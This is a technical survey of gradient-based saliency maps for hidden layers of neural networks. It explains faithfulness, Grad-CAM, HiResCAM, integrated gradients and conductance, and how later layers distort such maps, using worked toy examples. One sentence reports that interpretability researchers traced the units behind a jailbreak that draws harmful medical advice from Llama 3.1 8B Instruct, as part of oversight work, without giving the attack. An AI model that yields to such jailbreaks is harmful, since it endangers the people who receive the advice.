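# Reliability of gradient-based saliency maps for intermediate representations

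## Saliency maps, hidden layers and what it means for a map to be faithful

A saliency map is a set of scores meant to show how much each part of a neural network's input, or each unit inside the network, matters to a chosen output. For an image classifier, the scores usually belong to pixels, and software draws them as a heat map over the image. In gradient-based maps, the scores come from derivatives, which can be computed for every pixel or unit in one backward pass through the network. The same pass gives scores for the hidden layers, those between the input and the output, and researchers use these scores to find the internal parts of a model that contribute to an answer. Maps of hidden layers are harder to interpret than they look, because the derivatives pass through every later layer before reaching the one under study, and the scores therefore depend on those later layers too.

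### Layers, activations and derivatives

A neural network is a chain of layers. The first layer holds the input as a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and each later layer computes a new list from the previous one. The last layer holds the output, such as one score per kind of object, and the layers in between are called hidden layers. The numbers a hidden layer holds for a given input are its activations, and together they make up an intermediate representation. In the simplest design, each unit in a hidden layer computes one activation by multiplying the previous layer's numbers by weights learned in training, adding up the results and replacing a negative total with zero. This last step is called ReLU.

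*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy example of a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. For the input (0, 1), the first hidden layer's pre-activation values are 1, −2 and 1, so its activations are 1, 0 and 1. The second layer's pre-activation values are 3, −2 and 8, so its activations are 3, 0 and 8. We can complete the example by defining the output score as twice the second layer's first activation, which gives 6.

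The derivative of the score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score changes when that activation changes slightly and the others in its layer stay fixed. The three units of the first hidden layer have weights of 2, −7 and 1 into the only unit in the next layer that affects the score. The score is twice that unit's activation, so the derivatives are 4, −14 and 2. These derivatives describe only small changes. If the second activation increases by more than 3/7, the next unit's total input becomes negative, ReLU sets its activation to zero, and the score stops changing.

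In a real network with millions of units, a backward pass replaces nudging each unit in turn. The pass starts at the chosen output and works towards the input, using the chain rule to multiply the result so far by each layer's derivatives. At each layer, this gives the derivative of the output with respect to every unit there. In the toy network, continuing the pass to the two inputs gives 14 and 6.

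*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) makes the case for treating such derivatives as importance scores. If a class score were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it, with the derivatives as weights. Large derivatives mark the pixels that need the least change to move the score the most.

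### Splitting the network, and three different questions

To make a map at a hidden layer, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, cut the network in two:

$$f_{\text{full}} = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}}$$

The earlier part, $f_{\text{pre}}$, turns the input into the representation at the cut. The later part, $f_{\text{explain}}$, turns that representation into the output. Rao and colleagues treat the earlier part as preprocessing and apply an ordinary saliency method to the later part, as if the representation were its input. This lets any method for pixels work at any layer, but the map then explains only the later part of the network. Grad-CAM, a widely used method for image classifiers, normally stops its backward pass at the last convolutional layer (convolutional layers slide small filters across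 the image). Everything before that belongs to $f_{\text{pre}}$ and goes unexplained. Rao and colleagues call explaining only the later part a significantly easier task than explaining the whole network.

Once there is a cut, "what matters here?" can mean several things, and each has its own derivative.

| Question | Derivative | Layers it runs through |
|---|---|---|
| Which hidden units matter to the final output? | Output with respect to hidden unit | The later layers |
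| Which input elements drive a hidden unit or an intermediate output? | Hidden unit or intermediate output with respect to input | The earlier layers |
| Which hidden units affect other hidden units? | One hidden unit with respect to another before it | The layers between the two |

In the toy network, the importance scores of the first hidden layer's three units for the output are 4, −14 and 2. The first unit's derivatives with respect to the two inputs are 4 and 1, and the derivative of the next layer's third unit with respect to that first unit is −1. If we change the output to three times the third unit of the second hidden layer, the importance scores become −3, 12 and 27, even though the first hidden layer's activations are still 1, 0 and 1. The first unit's derivatives with respect to the inputs remain 4 and 1 because they don't depend on anything after that unit. The earlier layers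 affect the importance scores by producing the activations at which the derivatives are evaluated, but their weights are not factors in those derivatives.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) uses the chain rule to write the derivative of an output with respect to a pixel as a sum over the units of any hidden layer. Each term is the output's derivative with respect to the unit times the unit's derivative with respect to the pixel. A complete account would therefore need a score for every combination of input, hidden unit and output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) calls the resulting three-dimensional array intractable, so it scores hidden units against the top output alone. Every hidden-layer map involves some choice like this, and choosing a different output gives a different map.

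The distinction is easy to miss in software. Captum, Facebook AI's library for PyTorch, offers "layer attribution", which scores how much each hidden unit contributes to the output, and "neuron attribution", which scores how much each input contributes to a chosen hidden unit. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) describe both in *Captum* as mostly slight modifications of the usual method for attributing an output to the inputs.

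Some studies chain the questions on purpose. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) looked in a middle layer of an image classifier for the unit that most raised the score for "sports car" relative to "convertible", then traced it back to the pixels. In most images it led to the roof of the car. The resulting map shows pixels, and the tracing used only the earlier layers, but the choice of unit depended on the later ones. For language models, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, compute all three kinds of score for individual units: how much each input word contributed to a unit, how much the unit contributed to each candidate next word, and how strongly units affect one another.

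### Faithful, plausible, well placed

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. A saliency map is faithful to the extent that its scores match what the model computes. A map can easily have one property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and make better decisions with them, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

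For this reason they want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. Somebody who could see that a map was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the map. In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a standard classifier assigns the label "greyhound" to a photograph of a dog guarding a book, and Grad-CAM highlights the area of the book and no part of the dog. The map looks wrong and may be, but the classifier might have relied on that region, and there is no ground truth to compare the map with.

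The remaining option is to treat the map as a prediction and test it. Removing the highest-scoring parts should change the output, and removing the lowest-scoring parts should leave it roughly the same. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this test presupposes that the parts contribute independently, an assumption they report without endorsing. They also argue for measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict, because an explanation simpler than the model loses information and so will always fail on some input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this view for a much newer kind of explanation, in which text describes a model's activations.

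Localisation, which measures how much of a map falls on the object in the image, is separate from faithfulness. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest and got an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Their network had not been trained on object positions, so this result shows that the maps carried information about where objects were. But a map can miss the object and still be faithful to the model. Rao and colleagues describe a grid of four photographs with dogs of different breeds in two opposite corners. The breeds share low-level features, and the second dog influences the network's score for the first, so a map that marks both dogs may be faithful even though it localises badly.

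### What the later layers use, and what the representation contains

People conclude from hidden-layer maps both that the highlighted units are the ones the later layers use and that the map reveals what the representation contains. A gradient map can support only the first conclusion, and only to the extent that it is faithful.

Derivatives and use are so closely linked that *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) defines a model as using a piece of information if the later layers have a non-zero gradient with respect to the part of the representation that holds it. Saturation and redundant copies of the information complicate this definition. Such a gradient does not show what information the representation holds. In the toy network with its original output, the third unit of the second hidden layer has the largest activation of all, 8, but a derivative of exactly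 zero. Whatever the unit encodes about the input would be the same if the network had a different output.

Trained models show the same gap. Researchers usually find out what a representation contains by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the frozen activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes reliably recover linguistic properties that a model cannot use for its own task. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one setting, when a model picked the wrong answer, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a representation may contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

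A high score is also poor evidence of what a place in the network represents. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, consider a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by storing the sum of the first two in one place and a copy of the third in another. A saliency method would give each place a single number for its contribution to the total, but an observer couldn't tell from these scores that one place holds a sum and the other a copy. To find that out, Geiger and colleagues replace the contents of one place with what it held for a different input, then check whether the output changes as it should if their hypothesis about that place is right.

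So information may be present even when the score is low, and a high score does not identify what that information is. Probes have the opposite weakness, since they can detect specific information but do not show whether the model uses it.

### From pixels to language-model components

Simonyan et al. introduced gradient maps for large image classifiers in 2013, noting that others had already used a similar technique for Bayesian classifiers. The same year, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) presented pictures of the image features that excite hidden units at any layer. Simonyan et al. showed that the two calculations were nearly identical, apart from how they treat ReLU. From 2016, Grad-CAM made maps at convolutional layers common. In 2018, Leino et al. and Dhamdhere et al. scored hidden units themselves, and from 2023 researchers applied gradient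 scores to the components of language models.

One reason to study hidden units is that they can play the same part in different images, whereas the pixels that matter in one photograph of a sports car are of no use for the next. Dhamdhere and colleagues found one filter in an image classifier that responded to glare across different pictures and another that responded to red regions. Another reason is to save compute. The direct way to learn what a unit does is to change it and rerun the model, and Arora and colleagues say that researchers turned to gradients in language models because they approximate doing this for every unit with less compute. Arora and colleagues themselves want to help oversee AI systems whose internal computations people cannot read. They used gradient scores to find groups of units responsible for a jailbreak that gets harmful medical advice out of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct,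 an open language model.

Reliability is still a concern. Barez and colleagues recommend attribution methods for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but consider them insufficient on their own for explaining the internal computation. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that experiments had verified only 7% of interpretability claims.

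The available experiments isolate different parts of the problem. Some randomise the weights of the later layers and check whether the map changes. Others build images in which the experimenter knows which regions can affect the output, or attach different classification heads to one frozen representation. The most direct experiments change hidden units and compare the effect on the output with the units' saliency scores. Other studies examine intermediate outputs, such as a predicted concept that a later part of the system uses. There, the map has to explain a value inside the system, and the final answer may be irrelevant.

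## How gradient maps are computed at a hidden layer

A map of a hidden layer starts from the layer's activations and the derivatives from the backward pass. Guided backpropagation and relevance propagation change the rules of the backward pass. Most other methods use the standard backward pass and differ in how they combine the activations and derivatives. That difference can affect whether a region of an image appears to support an answer or count against it.

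### The gradient, alone and times the activation

In an image classifier, each filter of a convolutional layer produces a grid of activations, known as a channel, with one activation per position. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $y^c$ the network's score for class $c$. The backward pass gives

$$g^k_{ij} = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The plain gradient map uses only these derivatives. Each position usually has many channels, and the most common way to combine their derivatives into one number is to take the largest absolute value, $\max_k |g^k_{ij}|$.

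Gradient×activation multiplies each derivative by the activation, giving $g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$. In the toy network with an output of 6, the three units of the first hidden layer have derivatives of 4, −14 and 2 and activations of 1, 0 and 1. A plain gradient map ranks the second unit first, although its activation is 0. The products are 4, 0 and 2. They add up to the output because the toy network has no constant terms in its later layers. In most real networks, the products do not add up exactly to the score.

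### Grad-CAM and the averaging step

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, averages the gradient before multiplying. It first computes one weight per channel, the mean of that channel's gradient over all $Z$ positions. It then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels together and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}, \qquad L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

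The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, which software enlarges and lays over the photograph. They added the ReLU to keep only the features that increase the class score, and expected positions with negative values to belong to other classes. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less well.

Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients over positions probably comes from an older method, class activation mapping (CAM). CAM works only for networks that average each channel over all positions and then apply one layer of class weights. In these networks, the gradient is the same at every position in a channel, so averaging it loses no information. Grad-CAM also averages in networks where the gradient varies across positions.

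Suppose a layer has one channel with two positions. The activations are (2, 2), the gradients are (3, −1), and the class score is the weighted sum 3×2 − 1×2 = 4. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 1 and produces the map (2, 2), so both positions appear to raise the score equally. Gradient×activation gives (6, −2), which correctly shows that the second position lowers the score, since setting its activation to zero raises the score from 4 to 6. Both maps sum to 4, but Grad-CAM assigns half of that total to the position that lowers the score.

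### HiResCAM's argument against averaging

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, build their case on this problem. A single weight can only stretch, shrink or flip a channel's whole pattern of activations. If the later layers treat the left side of the channel as evidence for a class and the right side as evidence against it, no single weight can express that. HiResCAM therefore multiplies first and adds over channels afterwards:

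$$L^c_{\text{HiResCAM}} = \sum_k g^k \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying position by position, so the formula is gradient×activation summed over channels. For display, Draelos and Carin replace negative values with zero. In the example, the viewer sees (6, 0) and cannot tell whether the second position was harmful or irrelevant.

Their proof covers networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. There the score is $y^c = \sum_{k,i,j} w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij} + b$, where $b$ is a constant. The gradient is just the weight $w^k_{ij}$, so the HiResCAM map consists of the very terms that the network adds up to get its score. Whether Grad-CAM agrees depends on what comes after the convolutions:

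| After the last convolutional layer | The two maps at that layer | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, then one fully connected layer (standard ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet) | Identical after rescaling | Both |
| One fully connected layer, no pooling | Can differ | HiResCAM only |
| Several fully connected layers (VGG) | Can differ | Neither |

When several layers follow the hidden layer, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the current activations, and the products of gradients and activations may not equal what each position contributes. This also applies to maps at earlier layers, even in a ResNet.

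Draelos and Carin also measured how far each method's maps lay from the locations the model used, in two networks modified to end in a single fully connected layer. Grad-CAM's distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 across kinds of object. HiResCAM's was always zero by definition, because they defined the locations used as the products that HiResCAM computes. Their chest scan examples better illustrate the practical risk. For two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM gave the impression that the same model had relied on the heart and the body wall.

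Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the argument without using Grad-CAM or HiResCAM as the standard. They trained a VGG-like classifier with the weights from the bottom nine of the last convolutional layer's 14 rows fixed at zero, so the lowest 24% of the image could not affect the output. They then made 200 images, each showing two animals of the same kind, one of them in that region. About 22% of the Grad-CAM map, measured by L2 norm, fell in the region, compared with 0% for HiResCAM.

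In the two-position example, if the later layers ignore the second position, its gradient is zero. With gradients of (4, 0), the average is 2, and Grad-CAM again marks both positions equally, at (4, 4). Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which compute their channel weights by rerunning the network instead of using gradients, still put between 18% and 21% of their maps in the dead zone. This suggests that the cause is the single weight per channel rather than the gradient. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that in a simple masked network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image has any non-zero pixels, including in the masked half.

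The difference is not always visible. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), which classified malware files converted to images, found the two kinds of map strikingly similar, but predicted larger differences at intermediate layers, where the grids are finer.

### Weights for every position

Layer-CAM, from Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, also gives every position its own weight, but discards negative gradients before adding up the channels:

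$$L^c_{\text{Layer-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \text{ReLU}(g^k)\odot A^k\Big)$$

For the single channel above, Layer-CAM gives (6, 0), the same as HiResCAM after its display step. The two methods differ if a second channel has a gradient×activation of 1 at the second position. HiResCAM adds −2 and 1 to get −1, so it shows nothing there. Layer-CAM removes the −2 before adding, so it shows 1, and a position that lowers the score overall appears to support the class. Removing negative values suits the goal of Jiang and colleagues, who wanted to outline objects more precisely by combining coarse maps from late layers with finer ones from earlier layers. When the map is used to explain a score, however, this step loses information about how the channels offset one another.

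*Zoom-CAM*, by Shi, Khademi and colleagues, defines a map for any intermediate layer by summing gradient×activation over channels and setting negative totals to zero. Apart from a constant, this is the same map as HiResCAM as displayed. Per-position weights bring the gradient's noise into the map. To avoid this noise, *Poly-CAM* (2022) combined several layers without using gradients. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) instead describes the variation lost by averaging as the distribution of relevance within the channel. It keeps per-position weights and separates the gradient's dominant structure from the rest.

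### NormGrad and the "extract and aggregate" scheme

*There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong et al., 2020) gives a common derivation of several of these maps, starting from the weight gradients used in training. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so the gradient for those weights is a sum with one term per position. The method first extracts these terms, which measure how much each position would contribute to the weight update in a training step. It then aggregates each term, which may be a vector or a matrix, into a single score.

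To use the scheme anywhere in a network, Rebuffi and colleagues imagine inserting an extra layer that leaves its input unchanged. It might multiply every channel by 1, or add 0 to it. The network computes the same output as before, but the imaginary layer has weights, and those weights have a gradient. For a layer that multiplies channel $k$ by $s_k = 1$, the gradient of a target $T$ is

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial s_k} = \sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$$

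The term for each position is gradient×activation, and adding over channels gives the HiResCAM map. Other imaginary layers give other maps:

| Imaginary layer | Term at each position | Aggregation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0 to each channel | $g$ | Largest absolute value | Plain gradient |
| Multiplies each channel by 1 | $g \odot A$ | Sum | Gradient×activation |
| Multiplies each channel by 1 | $g \odot A$ | Drop negatives, take the norm | Selective NormGrad |
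| 1×1 convolution that copies its input | Every product of a gradient and an activation | Norm | NormGrad |

In the last row the term is a matrix, because a convolution can mix any channel with any other. Its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) simplifies to $\|g_{ij}\|\,\|A_{ij}\|$, the length of the gradient vector at that position times the length of the activation vector.

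For example, a position with two channels might have activations (2, 2) and gradients (3, −3). Gradient×activation gives 6 and −6, which sum to 0. The plain gradient gives 3, selective NormGrad gives 6, and NormGrad gives 12. The 0 is, to a first approximation, the position's net effect on the score. The 12 measures how strongly the position would change the weights in training, regardless of direction, so it is a mistake to read a NormGrad map as evidence in favour of a class.

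Grad-CAM fits the scheme only when the gradient is the same at every position, as it is just before global average pooling. Otherwise, Grad-CAM averages the gradient across positions and loses the separate terms that the scheme needs. The imaginary layer makes little difference to NormGrad maps. Rebuffi and colleagues compared maps made with and without it and found an average correlation between 94% and 99.5%, depending on the network layer.

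### Adding up gradients along a path

All the maps so far use the gradient at a single point, which can mislead when the output curves or flattens as the activation changes. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a hidden unit $y = 2x$ that feeds an output which rises with $y$ but stops at 1. At $x = 1$, the activation is 2, the output is 1, and the gradient is zero, so gradient×activation gives the unit no credit, even though the output would be 0 without it. Gradient×activation can also give a unit too much credit. If the output is $\max(y-1, 0)$ and $y$ is 1.1, it gives the unit 1.1, although the output is only 0.1.

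Integrated gradients deals with both cases by comparing the input with a baseline, such as a black image, and adding up gradients on the way from one to the other. At a hidden layer there are two ways to do this. Layer integrated gradients, as Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* define it, follows a straight line from the layer's activations for the baseline, $a'$, to its activations for the input, $a$. For unit $j$ the score is

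$$\text{LayerIG}_j = (a_j - a'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_{\text{explain}}(a' + t(a-a'))}{\partial a_j}\,dt$$

Here $f_{\text{explain}}$ is the later part of the network. Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, moves the input in a straight line instead and measures how much of the effect passes through unit $j$:

$$\text{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

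In this formula $F$ is the whole network, $x$ and $x'$ are the input and the baseline, and the derivatives are those at the point $x' + t(x-x')$. The sum over every pixel made conductance slow, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one experiment to 100 images because their software scaled badly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the sum. By the chain rule, the terms for all the pixels add up to the rate at which the unit's own activation changes along the path, so

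$$\text{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{d a_j}{dt}\,dt$$

In practice, a program moves the input from the baseline in $n$ small steps. At each step, it multiplies the output's gradient at the unit by the change in the unit's activation since the previous step. It then adds up the products. In a test by Shrikumar and colleagues on a digit classifier, ten steps took 564 seconds, while multiplying a single gradient by the difference from the baseline took about 14 seconds. They noted that better batching would narrow the gap.

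The two methods differ on a small network with a single input $x$, hidden units $a_1 = x$ and $a_2 = x^2$, and output $a_1a_2$. The output rises from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at the input $x = 1$.

| Method | Score of $a_1$ | Score of $a_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×activation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Layer integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Both path methods satisfy completeness, meaning that a layer's scores add up to the change in the output, but they divide the credit differently. Completeness alone therefore cannot determine which division is right. Layer integrated gradients evaluates the later layers along a straight line, at points such as (1/2, 1/2), which no input to this network can produce. Conductance uses only activations that some input between the baseline and the real one produces, but its scores then also depend on the earlier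 layers. If the second unit computed $x^3$ instead, the activations at both ends of the path would stay the same, so the layer integrated gradients would not change, but the conductances would become 1/4 and 3/4.

Conductance does not need a spatial grid, so researchers can also use it outside image models. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applied it to individual units in a cross-encoder, a language model that reads a search query and a document together and scores the document's relevance.

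### Choices that every map leaves open

A gradient map depends on more than the method used. *Interpretability methods*, the documentation for the TorchCAM software library, defines a class activation map relative to a layer, an output and a class. Path methods also need a baseline.

For Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because they expected its units to respond to meaningful things, such as parts of objects, while retaining information about their location. The choice of layer matters more for Grad-CAM than for methods that keep a separate gradient at each position. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that averaging the gradients gives every position the same channel weights, whatever is in that part of the image. At an earlier layer, where a channel may respond to both dogs and cats, the map therefore cannot separate them.

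**Target.** Most methods differentiate the class score before the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. This score is known as the logit. Differentiating the logarithm of the probability $p^c$ gives a different map:

$$\frac{\partial \log p^c}{\partial A} = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A} - \sum_m p^m\frac{\partial y^m}{\partial A}$$

The sum on the right runs over all classes. A unit that raises every logit by the same amount favours no class over another, so it scores zero in a probability map, but it scores highly in a logit map. Shrikumar and colleagues kept logits and corrected for this by subtracting each unit's average contribution across classes. They avoided probabilities because these saturate when a model is almost certain, and then barely respond to small changes. The usual training loss, $-\log p^c$ for the correct class, reverses the sign of every gradient,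 so a ReLU designed for class scores would keep the positions that count against the class.

The target can be an output other than an object class, such as the answer to a question about an image. In a short paper also titled *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) asked a model for the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for "red" covered the lower, red part, and the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap. They also used the log probability of a whole caption as a target.

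Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and gradient×activation need no baseline, though multiplying by the activation implicitly compares it with zero. Path methods, such as layer integrated gradients, use an explicit baseline. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest a black image for vision models and an all-zero word embedding for text. If the first position in the two-position example also had an activation of 2 for the black image, layer integrated gradients would give it a score of 0 instead of 6, because the score would measure how much this image adds compared with a black one rather than how much the position contributes. Attribution patching, in language models, uses a second real input as the baseline.

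Summing across channels at each position lets positive and negative evidence cancel, taking the maximum keeps only the strongest channel, and taking a norm discards the sign. Researchers who want to know which filters matter, rather than which positions, can sum over positions instead, as Dhamdhere and colleagues did to get one conductance for each filter.

**Enlargement.** Stretching a 14 by 14 grid over a photograph 224 pixels wide makes each cell a 16 by 16 pixel square. This assumes that a position in the hidden layer corresponds to the same place in the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this assumption "a huge leap of trust", but accepts that it roughly holds because convolutional networks keep information local. However, each position in a late layer draws on a region much larger than its square, which the enlarged map does not show.

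This error can be large. In the masked network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, HiResCAM correctly gave zero to the bottom nine rows of the hidden grid, which the later layers could not use. When enlarged, those rows covered 61% of the image, but only 24% of the image could not affect the network's answer. The remaining 37% could still affect it because the convolutions had carried information from those pixels into the rows that the later layers used.

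## How later layers enter the map through backpropagation

The backward pass multiplies together the derivatives of all the later layers. Writing out this product shows how each kind of component, such as a ReLU or a normalisation layer, affects the scores. Some of these effects are necessary in a map of what the model uses, but others hide units that matter or add noise.

### The product of derivatives

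Let $h_m$ be the list of activations at layer $m$ of a network with $n$ layers. Each layer has a matrix of derivatives, $J_m$, whose entries give the rate at which each unit of layer $m$ changes with each unit of layer $m-1$. At hidden layer $l$, the gradient of the score for class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_l} = J_{l+1}^\top\, J_{l+2}^\top \cdots J_n^\top\, v^c$$

The list $v^c$ selects the output, with a 1 for class $c$ and a 0 for every other class. The backward pass evaluates the product from right to left, so it starts with the last layer.

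Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the gradient of a plain ReLU network this way, with each matrix equal to $J_m = M_m W_m$. Here $W_m$ holds the layer's weights, and $M_m$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The toy network has one such layer after its first hidden layer. Its output is twice the first unit of the second hidden layer, so the gradient at that layer is (2, 0, 0). Because that unit is active, multiplying the 2 by its incoming weights of 2, −7 and 1 gives the earlier scores of 4, −14 and 2.

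The earlier layers affect this product only through the ReLU masks, by determining which units are active. When a single linear layer follows the hidden layer, there are no masks in the product, so the plain gradient is the same for every image and the map depends only on the head, the last part of the network. Multiplying the gradient by the activations makes the map depend on the image again.

### What each component does to the signal

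Weights rescale and mix the signal. A unit's score is the sum of the scores of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. If a unit feeds two units with equal scores through weights of 5 and −5, its own score is zero.

During backpropagation, a ReLU passes the gradient unchanged if its unit was active for this input and blocks it otherwise. A unit is active if its activation is above zero, which is a poor measure of importance. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, found many active units in the background regions of photographs, at every convolutional layer of a trained classifier. The ReLUs at these units pass the gradient, so the background receives scores too.

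Max-pooling is a stricter gate. It keeps only the largest activation in a small group, so that activation gets the whole gradient and the others get none. If a group holds 5.0 and 4.9, the first gets a derivative of 1 and the second a derivative of 0, although removing the first would lower the pooled value by only 0.1. Average pooling divides the gradient equally among the group.

Sigmoid and softmax functions shrink the gradient when they saturate, meaning their outputs are close to 0 or 1. The derivative of a probability $p$ with respect to its logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.99. A single sigmoid at the end of a network shrinks every score by the same factor, so the ranking of units doesn't change. Inside a network, a saturated function shrinks only the part of the gradient that passes through it, which can change the ranking. This happens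 in language models, whose attention layers use a softmax to set how much each word draws on the others. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that gradients miss important components when an attention weight is saturated on one prompt but would change if activations from another prompt replaced the originals.

Normalisation couples units that otherwise have nothing to do with each other. RMSNorm, a common type in language models, divides every activation in a layer by their root mean square. Suppose a layer has activations (1, 1) and the output is the first activation after normalisation:

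$$y = \frac{h_1}{\sqrt{(h_1^2+h_2^2)/2}}$$

The output is 1, and the gradients are 1/2 and −1/2. The second unit gets a negative score because increasing it raises the divisor. Gradient×activation gives the same two numbers, which add up to 0 rather than to the output of 1. The scores add up to 0 for any activations, because scaling all the activations by the same factor leaves the output of RMSNorm unchanged.

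Software sometimes treats the divisor as a constant, which would give gradients of 1 and 0 here. *ConwayNet* (2026) measured the effect of this on a network that normalises each image before processing it. A small change to the image in a random direction changed the output at a rate of −2.86, matching the exact derivative. With the image statistics held constant, the computed derivative was −1.49. The network was the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the backward pass. Batch normalisation, the usual type in image classifiers, normally uses stored averages after training, so it only rescales and shifts each channel and does not couple units.

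### Skip connections and the number of paths

Many modern networks consist of blocks that add their output to their input. The direct route around a block, a skip connection, contributes an identity matrix to the derivative, so each factor in the product becomes $I + G_m$, where $G_m$ is the derivative of the block itself. With two blocks after the hidden layer, the product multiplies out to

$$(I+G_2)(I+G_1) = I + G_1 + G_2 + G_2G_1$$

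The signal therefore takes four paths back to the hidden layer: around both blocks, through either one, or through both. Each additional block doubles the number of paths. Contributions from different paths can cancel, and a small error in one path's estimate can then wipe out most of the total. Kramár and colleagues identify this as a second reason why gradients miss components.

Short paths contribute most of the gradient. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, sampled individual paths through a trained image classifier with 110 layers in 54 blocks. Over 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with each block it crosses, so most of it came from paths through only 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers). Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, found the same dominance of short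 paths in untrained networks made of the feedforward blocks used in language models. Everett also showed that in a plain network, without skip connections, repeated multiplication leaves the product with only a few effective directions. The maps for different outputs would then all be combinations of the same few patterns.

The number of later layers is a poor guide to how much they distort a map. In trained language models, some later blocks barely alter the signal. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained models with 12 to 32 layers and found that the derivative matrices of blocks came closer to the identity as models got deeper. In the 32-layer model, replacing a layer with a linear approximation raised the loss by more than 10% for only about half of the layers. A gradient should be fairly accurate across the other layers,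 because the derivative of a linear layer holds for large changes as well as small ones.

### Small cases in which the map is right, and in which it fails

Four later parts, each simple enough to check by hand, separate two problems. In the table, removing a unit means setting its activation to zero.

| Later part | Activations | Output | Gradients | Drop in output on removing $h_1$ | On removing $h_2$ | On removing both |
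|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A: $3h_1 + h_2$ | (1, 1) | 4 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Head B: $h_1 + 3h_2$ | (1, 1) | 4 | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $\min(1, h_1)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| $\min(1, h_1 + h_2)$ | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

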